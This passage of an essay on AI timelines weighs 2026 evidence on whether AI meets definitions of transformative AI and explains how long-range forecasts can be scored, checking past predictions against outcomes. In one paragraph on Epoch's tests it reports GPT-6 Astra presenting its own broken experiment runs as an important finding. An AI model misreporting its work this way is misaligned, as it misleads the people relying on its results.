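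A small experiment found a more modest figure for a narrower comparison. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave people one of two Claude models and eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI, the experiment doesn't measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

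AI is weakest at research judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, the company's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development had come from people. But they also said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

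Someone persuaded by Cotra's calculation could reasonably think that AI already contributes more to research at Anthropic than the human staff do. That would still not satisfy Karnofsky's wording, which requires AI to perform *all* the necessary functions without human help, and choosing what to work on is one of them.

### Could AI do most jobs, or the work behind half of all wages?

AI meets Karnofsky's description of paid work if it can do either most jobs or the work that earns over half of all wages, at roughly the cost of people. The wage threshold is probably easier to reach, since office work tends to pay more than farming or cleaning. An AI that could only use a computer might therefore be able to do half of the world's work, measured by wages, without being able to do most jobs.

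The research group Epoch AI tested how close AI is to doing ordinary office work by giving models its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have sent it back for revision on every task.

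A careful junior employee might have caught some of the mistakes. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a graph too cluttered to read easily. However, Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. They repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six reached the employee standard.

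Epoch's staff are researchers, so their tasks are harder than much office work. But AI should be best at this kind of work, because it is done on a computer and mostly involves text, data and code. If AI can't yet do these tasks unaided, it probably can't do the work behind half of all wages, which includes nursing, building and driving.

Cost is less of an obstacle than quality. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher per day. That comes to about $420 a shift, or $53 an hour, though the figure is rough because it divides a median by an average. Employers in rich countries pay many professionals that much, but most of the world's workers earn far less. Simpler work wouldn't need OpenAI's best model, though.

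### Is AI itself driving a transition?

Karnofsky gave surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of AI-centred technology that might itself drive a change as large as the industrial revolution. AI that improves AI also fits this category, because his description of AI doing scientists' work covers only AI that develops some *other* technology.

The United States is home to most of the leading laboratories, but its economy shows no change on that scale. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that output grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, helped by spending on AI. That is fast for the United States, but many earlier quarters were similar. A machine that replaced or sped up workers should also raise output per hour worked. This was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business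 productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), which is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Some of the growth comes from building AI, which is weak evidence of how useful it is. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that constructing data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

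Employment figures are more suggestive. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (described in Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people and names AI as a possible cause. But the decline began when the best model could complete tasks of only a few minutes, so something other than AI's abilities probably started it.

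None of this rules out that a transition has begun. Muehlhauser allowed for a change that is more or less locked in before anyone can see it in statistics. The best case for thinking so is the acceleration at Anthropic, because faster AI research produces better AI, which could speed up the research again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps improving itself.)

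In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that AI is much better at AI research than he had realised, but is less sure that the process will be self-reinforcing. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if they generate ideas faster than they can test them, extra labour stops helping. Davidson thinks a doubling of progress rules out the strongest version of this worry, though a shortage of computing power could still arrive later. He also notes that some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, not from AI doing the research. Even very fast improvement in AI would not meet Karnofsky's description until it changed the rest of the economy, so this part of the definition remains open.

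### Why ability can run ahead of economic effect

An AI that does most of a job well can still save an employer little. Suppose a job has ten steps and the AI has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole job correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If nobody can tell in advance which 40% of the results will be wrong, someone has to check them all. A modest improvement in reliability could then have a large effect, because the employer could stop checking. Hong and colleagues expect economic effects to grow in this way, as one task after another passes the standard for human work.

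Employees also get better at their jobs. In June 2025 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) argued that companies weren't replacing people with language models mainly because the models don't improve in this way. A good human editor gradually learns a client's preferences, while a model loses most of what it has picked up when the session ends. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that on many useful tasks, including software engineering, models were failing for more basic reasons, such as being confused or bad at acting independently. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, so the problems Greenblatt described have become less severe. In Epoch's example of the cluttered graph, the model had plenty of samples and still missed the style, which suggests the host was also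 partly right.

Even perfectly capable AI would take time to spread. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI might spread faster because it could do much of the work of installing itself and training staff, but regulation could slow it down.

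Karnofsky's descriptions of scientific work and paid jobs concern what AI could do, so AI could meet either of them years before productivity rises. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore only indirect evidence that AI has not met them. The Epoch tasks that AI failed are much better evidence.

### High-level machine intelligence and 95% of economically valuable work

Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence is close to Karnofsky's description of paid jobs and is unmet for the same reasons. Muehlhauser's version has a loose cost requirement, and the six months of training it allows for each occupation could partly make up for models' difficulty with learning on the job. But it requires AI to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, and far more than 5% of occupations involve physical work, from plumbing to dentistry. The version in Grace and colleagues' survey covers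 every task, so it is even further from being met.

OpenAI's Charter sets a lower bar for AGI, requiring systems to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Some people prefer a threshold of 95% to "most". An AI that was perfect at everything done on a computer would still fail the 95% test, because building, care, cooking, transport and other hands-on work make up more than 5% of the economy.

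*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a definition that leaves out physical work. It requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and Mollick thinks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told the model to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming public parks and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of business students at the end of a semester. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and judged that AI probably can't yet run one consistently on its own.

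Mollick also asked the model to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the result would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the model didn't identify this problem until he complained. Mollick points out that his definition excludes most jobs, because they usually involve more than using a computer.

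How close an AI comes to meeting a definition can depend heavily on which tasks the definition counts. If computer tasks accounted for 40% of all wages and AI could do nine-tenths of them, it would score 90% on a definition like Mollick's and 36% on one that counted all paid work. Benchmark scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, left industries such as government and real estate out of their test because they wanted to track the areas where the best models will matter most. That is a sensible way to compare models, but a high score on such a test is weak evidence that AI can do most of the world's work.

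## How can a forecast be graded before its date arrives?

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by May 2036, which is still more than nine years away. Only the arrival of transformative AI could settle the forecast before then.

Long-range forecasts are generally hard to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined the accuracy of past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program counts. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and a properly designed experiment would take at least ten years to give a result. But how forecasters change their minds and how they spread their probability over the years can provide some weaker evidence sooner.

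### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score* grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative. Suppose Ann gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2036 and Ben gives it 40%.

| Outcome | Ann (10%) | Ben (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives by 2036 | ln 0.10 = −2.30 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 |
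| It does not | ln 0.90 = −0.11 | ln 0.60 = −0.51 |

The difference between two forecasters' scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If AI arrives, Ben leads by 1.39 because he gave that outcome four times the probability Ann did. If it doesn't, Ann leads by 0.41 because her 90% is one and a half times his 60%.

Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If Ann believes the probability is 10%, she expects to score −0.33 by saying so. If she says 1% to sound tough-minded, she expects −0.47, because the penalty would be so large in the unlikely case of an arrival. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*.

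A single outcome reveals little about a 10% forecast. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, Ann will have given a 90% chance to what happened, and a sceptic who said 1% will have given it 99%, which is only slightly better. An arrival would be more informative, favouring Ann over the sceptic by ten to one. But it wouldn't prove that 10% was too low, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Distinguishing between similar forecasts takes many outcomes. If each of a series of independent events has a 10% chance, it takes about 80 outcomes, on average, to favour a forecaster who says 10% over one who says 20% by 20 to 1.

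### How far should a forecaster expect to change her mind?

Ann's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that next year's models will be a large advance, and that she would then say 34%. Otherwise she would say 4%. The average is 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 4% = 10%, so a forecast of 10% today is consistent. If she would actually say 50% after a large advance, she should say about 13% today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

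A forecaster can expect to revise her probability in a particular direction, as long as the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals her current one. Ann knows she has an 80% chance of lowering her figure next year. In a 2023 essay on predictable changes of mind, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She expects to become more confident, but a small chance of a very large fall balances the likely small rise.

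Forecasts with deadlines often drift in this way. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes Scott Alexander asking how suspicious to be of a wartime forecast on the website Metaculus that fell almost every day. A steady fall can be rational, because each day without the event leaves less time for it to happen. Someone who in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, spread evenly over the 20 years, and learned nothing except that it hadn't arrived, would be down to about 5% by 2026.

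A consistent forecaster's probability is unlikely to rise to many times its starting value. If it starts at *p*, the chance that it ever reaches a higher level *c* is at most *p*/*c*. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939.

Suppose a ticket pays £100 if transformative AI arrives by 2036. Ann will always buy or sell it at the price she considers fair, which is £10 while her probability is 10%. A trader buys one from her, planning to sell it back if her price ever reaches £50 and to keep it until 2036 otherwise. If Ann's prices are fair, the trader gets back £10 on average. The ticket's value is never negative, so this average is at least £50 times the chance that her price reaches £50. That chance is therefore at most 10/50, or 20%. More generally, if *p* is the current probability and *q* is the chance that it ever reaches a higher value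 *c*, then *q* × *c* ≤ *p*. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville had a similar picture in mind, in which a gambler who starts with a little money and keeps betting has little chance of winning everything the casino has.

A forecaster can reach the limit just because time passes. Pruss (2023) discusses a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek in which a cable engineer will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. If every moment is equally likely, the chance of an afternoon visit is 50% at 8 a.m. If nobody has come by 10 a.m., four of the six remaining hours are in the afternoon, so the chance has risen to 67%. The chance that the engineer doesn't arrive before 10 a.m. is 75%, which equals the limit of 50/67.

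AI forecasters usually revise in jumps, which makes large rises rarer than the formula allows. For example, if everyone whose probability passes 50% lands on 60%, at most 17% (10/60) of those who start at 10% should ever pass 50%.

### Why early dates are a better test than medians

| Probability at the start | Later rises to | Should happen at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% of the time |
| 10% | 50% | 20% of the time |
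| 10% | 95% | 11% of the time |
| 50% | 95% | 53% of the time |

Suppose a forecaster whose median date for AI was 2050 is now 95% sure that it will arrive by then. That is a big change, but a consistent forecaster could have one like it about half the time. No evidence could make the test much stricter, because the new probability, *c*, can't exceed 100%, so *p*/*c* can't be smaller than the original probability, *p*, which is 50% here.

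The same forecaster's probability for an earlier date is more revealing. If she gave AI a 5% chance by 2030 and now gives it 50%, a rise that large should happen at most 10% of the time. Either she was unlucky or her original view was poor, and a rival who gave the intervening news a higher probability deserves some credit.

A forecaster can always pass this test by never changing her mind. Carlsmith warns against sticking to an old figure for the sake of consistency, and says it is better just to admit the mistake. The test also misleads when the later judgement is the worse one. Someone with a fear of flying, for example, may raise her estimate of the chance of a crash as soon as she boards, even though her earlier estimate was more accurate.

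Sometimes a forecaster can find an inconsistency in their own estimates without waiting for news. Carlsmith had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived (5/65). He realised that he expected to be far more frightened when he actually faced such AI than an 8% risk would warrant, so he decided 5% was too low.

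Many forecasts together can also show whether people change their minds too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the fact that a consistent person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as her uncertainty falls. Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecast that starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so its movement should average 0.09 by the time the question is resolved. A single rise from 10% to 50% adds 0.16. One such rise proves little, but if a large group of forecasters kept swinging up and down, their average movement would soon be too high.

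### What "at least 10%" does to the calculation

The formula needs a starting probability, and Karnofsky published only a minimum. If he privately believed 10% in 2016, the chance of his estimate rising to 50% should have been at most 20%. That limit is 50% if he started at 25%, and 80% if he started at 40%. If he already believed 50%, no rise was needed to reach it. His figure for 2036 later passed 50%, but outsiders can't tell from the 2016 statement how surprised he should have been.

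Karnofsky's claims that a maximally thorough investigation would give at least 10%, or at the very least 1%, are easier to test because the investigation didn't have to wait until 2036. They were separate predictions about what further study would find, since even a consistent forecaster's probability of 10% can fall to 1% as much as 91% of the time. (The chance that AI *doesn't* arrive would be rising from 90% to 99%, and 90/99 is about 91%.)

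Tom Davidson later carried out one such investigation at Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* gives his central estimate as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming it had not already arrived. This is a little below Karnofsky's 10% and well above his 1%, but AGI is harder to achieve than transformative AI, so the figure for transformative AI should be somewhat higher. Davidson also treated AI research as a series of trials that might each succeed, and left out most of what people knew about how AI systems work. His estimate is consistent with Karnofsky's claim, but his investigation was far from the maximally thorough one Karnofsky had in mind.

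### The date at which two forecasters tie

Two forecasters who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can work out in advance which dates would favour each of them. Whoever gave more probability to the actual arrival date gets the better logarithmic score. The *tie date* is the date to which both gave the same probability.

Suppose that at the start of 2020 two people each believe advanced AI has a constant chance of arriving each year until it does. One person's median arrival date is 2030 and the other's is 2050.

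1. For the 2030 forecaster, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived halves every 10 years, so after *t* years it is 2^(−*t*/10). For the 2050 forecaster it halves every 30 years, so it is 2^(−*t*/30).
2. If AI hasn't arrived, the 2030 forecaster gives it about a 6.7% chance in the next year and the 2050 forecaster about 2.3%. Over very short periods the ratio is exactly 3.
3. The probability each gives to arrival at time *t* is the chance of no arrival before then, multiplied by the chance of arrival at that moment. Dividing one forecaster's result by the other's gives 3 × 2^(−*t*/15).
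4. They tie when this ratio is 1, which means 2^(*t*/15) = 3. So *t* = 15 × log₂ 3 ≈ 23.8 years, which is near the start of 2044.

The tie comes later than 2040, the midpoint between the medians, because the 2030 forecaster still gives a 25% chance to dates after 2040, while the 2050 forecaster spreads her probability thinly over a very long period.

Arrival in 2030 would favour the 2030 forecaster by only 1.9 to 1, and arrival in 2050 would favour the 2050 forecaster by only 1.3 to 1. The two can also keep score before AI arrives. The 2030 forecaster gave a 62% chance that AI would not arrive before the end of 2026, and the 2050 forecaster gave 85%, so if it hasn't arrived by then, the 2050 forecaster leads by about 1.4 to 1. That score doesn't reflect how close AI has come in the meantime.

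The tie date also depends on the shape of the two distributions. Here are four pairs, all with medians of 2030 and 2050:

| Shape of the two distributions | Tie date |
|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance from 2020 | About 2044 |
| Bell curves of equal width | 2040 |
| Bell curves with standard deviations of 5 and 15 years | About 2038 |
| Bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale of years since 2020 | About 2037 |

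On the logarithmic scale, both forecasters think they could be wrong by the same *factor*, so their forecasts tie at 17.3 years, the geometric mean of 10 and 30.

Most published forecasts don't give enough detail to choose between these shapes. The philosopher Toby Ord, who is more explicit than most, told Wiblin (2026) in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that his median for transformative AI is 2038 and that his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. With a constant yearly chance and the same median, the upper end of that range would be only about 38 years away. Anyone who knew only his median and assumed a constant chance would badly underestimate how much probability he gives to much later dates. The full range matters in disputes such as the one in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where one participant compared two forecasters using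 a tie date of 2037.

### Hindsight, shifting definitions and shared evidence

Choosing examples afterwards can easily make forecasters look good or bad. Muehlhauser found that optimists about long-range forecasting tend to list forecasts that came true, while skeptics tend to list famous failures. If enough forecasters give different dates, somebody will be right by luck. A fairer method is to choose the people and statements before checking how they did, and to compare them with a simple baseline that was available at the time.

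One such baseline for Karnofsky's forecast is Müller and Bostrom's survey of prominent AI researchers. Karnofsky noted that the researchers' median answer gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2024, while their mean answer put that date at 2034. He considered high-level machine intelligence harder to achieve than transformative AI, so his minimum was no bolder than the researchers' forecasts. However, he distrusted the survey because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff.

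A forecaster can seem to have changed her mind when she has only used a different definition of AGI. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do every job by 2036, and a 60% chance that it will be able to do every job done on a computer by then. If she mentions the first number in one interview and the second in the next, her probability will seem to have doubled. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* warns that people often use different definitions of AGI at different times, and its chart treats several as similar enough to compare. A group's average forecast can also move when its membership changes, even if no individual has revised anything. *We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes that forecasters keep a public, dated record of their full probability distributions for one agreed definition, with a reason for every change.

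Agreement between forecasters can also be misleading. The chance of five people independently going from 10% to 50% is at most 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five are reacting to the same news, it could be as high as 1 in 5. AI safety forecasters were much closer to the second case, since many knew one another and all saw the same language models come out. In the 2025 discussion, the researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI recalled a good deal of deference to Open Philanthropy in some communities and to Yudkowsky in others, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

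Forecasters' results can be combined without knowing how much evidence the forecasters share. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* explains that results like these can always be averaged, but can be multiplied only under conditions such as independence. Suppose ten people started at 10%, and three of them rose to 50% while seven stayed where they were. Three probabilities grew by a factor of 5 and seven by a factor of 1, so the average factor is 2.2. Growth that large could happen up to 1/2.2 of the time, or 45%, so it isn't very surprising. The calculation works only if the ten were chosen in advance. Someone who picked out the three afterwards would get an average of 5 and greatly overestimate how surprised the group had been.

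## Which predictions with near dates have come due, and how did they do?

None of the main forecasts of advanced AI has reached its deadline, but people in and around the safety community made smaller predictions that have, about test scores, games, the size of training runs and school mathematics. A few people also gave dates for human-level AI that have now passed.

### A two-year claim about pronouns

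A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The task is to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone doesn't help, and guessing scores 50%.

Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. The other felt quite confident that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90% in two years, whatever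 techniques people used.

Yudkowsky wrote that about a year remained, so the deadline fell near the end of 2018 or the start of 2019. He also pointed to a paper from soon after the panel that reported 70%, though scores from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers tested only selected schemas. On the standard set of 273 schemas, Trinh and Le at Google reported 63.7% in June 2018, and OpenAI reported 70.7% for GPT-2 in February 2019. In July 2019 Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90.1% on the same set with a language model trained on WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar problems that they had built.

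So the panellist was right by about half a year. Yudkowsky had never said the prediction would fail. He complained that people who spoke confidently about decades had no ready answer about the next two years, and he suspected they were reporting how hard AGI would be to build with their current tools. The later scores give him some support, because by February 2019 they had risen seven points in eight months, with little sign that they would rise almost 20 more in the next five.

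### What machine-learning researchers predicted in 2016

Grace and colleagues ran the period's most useful survey for checking near-term predictions, because they asked about small achievements as well as large ones. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered in May and June 2016. They didn't mention the subject in the invitation, which made it less likely that only people with strong views about AI would reply.

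The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45. The nine years ended in 2025 with no such machines, which counts only slightly against a 10% forecast. Researchers who were asked about every *occupation* instead of every task gave a 10% chance within 20 years, or by 2036. Karnofsky also gave at least a 10% chance by 2036, but for a much less demanding event.

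Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it within 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts were based on expertise, the more accomplished researchers would probably have answered differently from the rest, and there probably wouldn't be a 44-year gap between continents.

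Still, other researchers surveyed at about the same time gave similar dates. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked specialists in AI and robotics a nearly identical question, and their median dates were 2061 and 2065 respectively. Walsh also reported Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Those dates may be earlier partly because the survey used a less demanding definition, and partly because 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI.

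#### The milestones

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In early 2023 a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities checked all 32 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Most of the outcomes below are taken from that check.

| Task | Median date forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
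|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Nobody had shown this by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | 2019, when the program Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Nobody had shown this by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Disputed: in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, but not the champions |
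| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | About 2022, with OpenAI's Whisper (disputed) |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex (disputed) |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |

The Putnam is an undergraduate competition that very good mathematicians find difficult. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The survey's median forecast was about 25 years too late, a far larger error than for any other task in the table.

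The survey's median date for research mathematics was later still: 2059 for AI that could routinely prove theorems good enough for the top journals and decide which theorems to prove. AI hasn't met that description, because people still choose the famous problems, but its part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 makes 2059 look very late.

The researchers expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and Rethink Priorities found that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29). Overall, their forecasts were neither clearly too slow nor clearly too fast, but text and code tasks became feasible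 sooner than they expected, and game and robot tasks later.

That good result depends on several close verdicts. The check counted the school essay as not yet feasible. The check's author later agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could write one, but left the verdict unchanged because Bing had come out too late. Counting Bing would have moved the score from 0.21 to 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%. The verdict on the Python task was also close, because the system was supposed to be given only a specification and some examples, but Codex had trained on a lot of public code that included the algorithms in question.

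Some of the misses may also reflect laboratories' interests more than AI's abilities. Angry Birds looks well suited to reinforcement learning, and the check's author thought no AI had beaten the best players mainly because no laboratory had seriously tried. If so, it is hard to mark a forecast of what laboratories *could* do as wrong.

### How the survey's dates moved

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, reports both rounds. The table shows the years by which the combined forecast reached 50% probability.

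| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported a 2019 survey that used a somewhat different definition of human-level machine intelligence. The survey's forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060.

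GPT-3 came out between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and had no visible effect on the forecasts. The predicted date for machines to be able to do every task moved by one year, and the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. The date for every task then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed had published at the leading conferences, so they could easily have known about GPT-3. Perhaps many of them worked in other areas and paid little attention to language models until these were widely used.

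The blogger Scott Alexander found other signs of this in the 2022 answers. Commenting on the Rethink Priorities check, he noted that respondents had predicted a wait of about five years for some milestones that ChatGPT met within months, and for at least one that AI had already clearly met. He concluded that the 2016 group might have been lucky. Oddly, researchers in the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared.

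The 13-year shift is smaller than the effect of the question's wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who were asked for the probability by fixed years implied a date 34 years away. The shift was probably still real, because even 34 years was a little less than the combined figure from 2022. The method of combining answers also matters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that averaging people's curves gives noticeably different results from taking their median, and its author had very little confidence about which was better.

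In 2016, respondents expected their own job, AI researcher, to last longest of the four they considered individually. The regional medians for automating it ranged from 80 years away among Europeans to 124 among North Americans, compared with 31 to 46 for surgeons. It is too early to call this forecast wrong. But by Anthropic's own estimate, AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development work by August 2026, while surgeons still do nearly all of their operating themselves.

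#### The newest figures

In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at forecasting world events). In answers from April and May, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

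These dates look similar to the 2023 survey's 2047, but the panel's question was easier to satisfy. It left out physical work and asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could beat a very good professional at 90% of the other tasks in every office-type job, for at most five times the cost. The median date was also conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. A 50% chance overall therefore corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their unconditional median is roughly 2057. By this measure, the panel was more cautious in 2026 than the conference authors had been in 2023.

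Others disagree with the panel by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement in 2017. He thought people would remain about as unsure until very near the end, and that no event would make it respectable to act as though AGI were close. The prediction about uncertainty has held up so far, but the one about respectability looks weaker, since more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

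### OpenAI's compute trend

In May 2018 Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which plotted the compute used to train the largest AI systems since 2012. That compute had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold between the image-recognition network AlexNet and the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. *AI and Compute* made no firm forecast, but said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term. Many people who expected advanced AI to arrive soon cited the chart.

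In a post for AI Impacts that July, Ryan Carey estimated how long the trend could remain affordable. Computing gets ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, while the compute used in the largest experiments was growing more than tenfold every year. For the trend to continue, the cost of the largest experiment would have to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million, so four more tenfold increases would bring the cost to $100 billion between early 2022 and mid-2023. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, and that the higher figures would require spending on the scale of a national project.

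The trend stopped almost immediately, long before money ran out. If it had continued from October 2017, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used over 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, among the largest runs of that time, used at most about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, about a thousandth of what the trend implied for that year.

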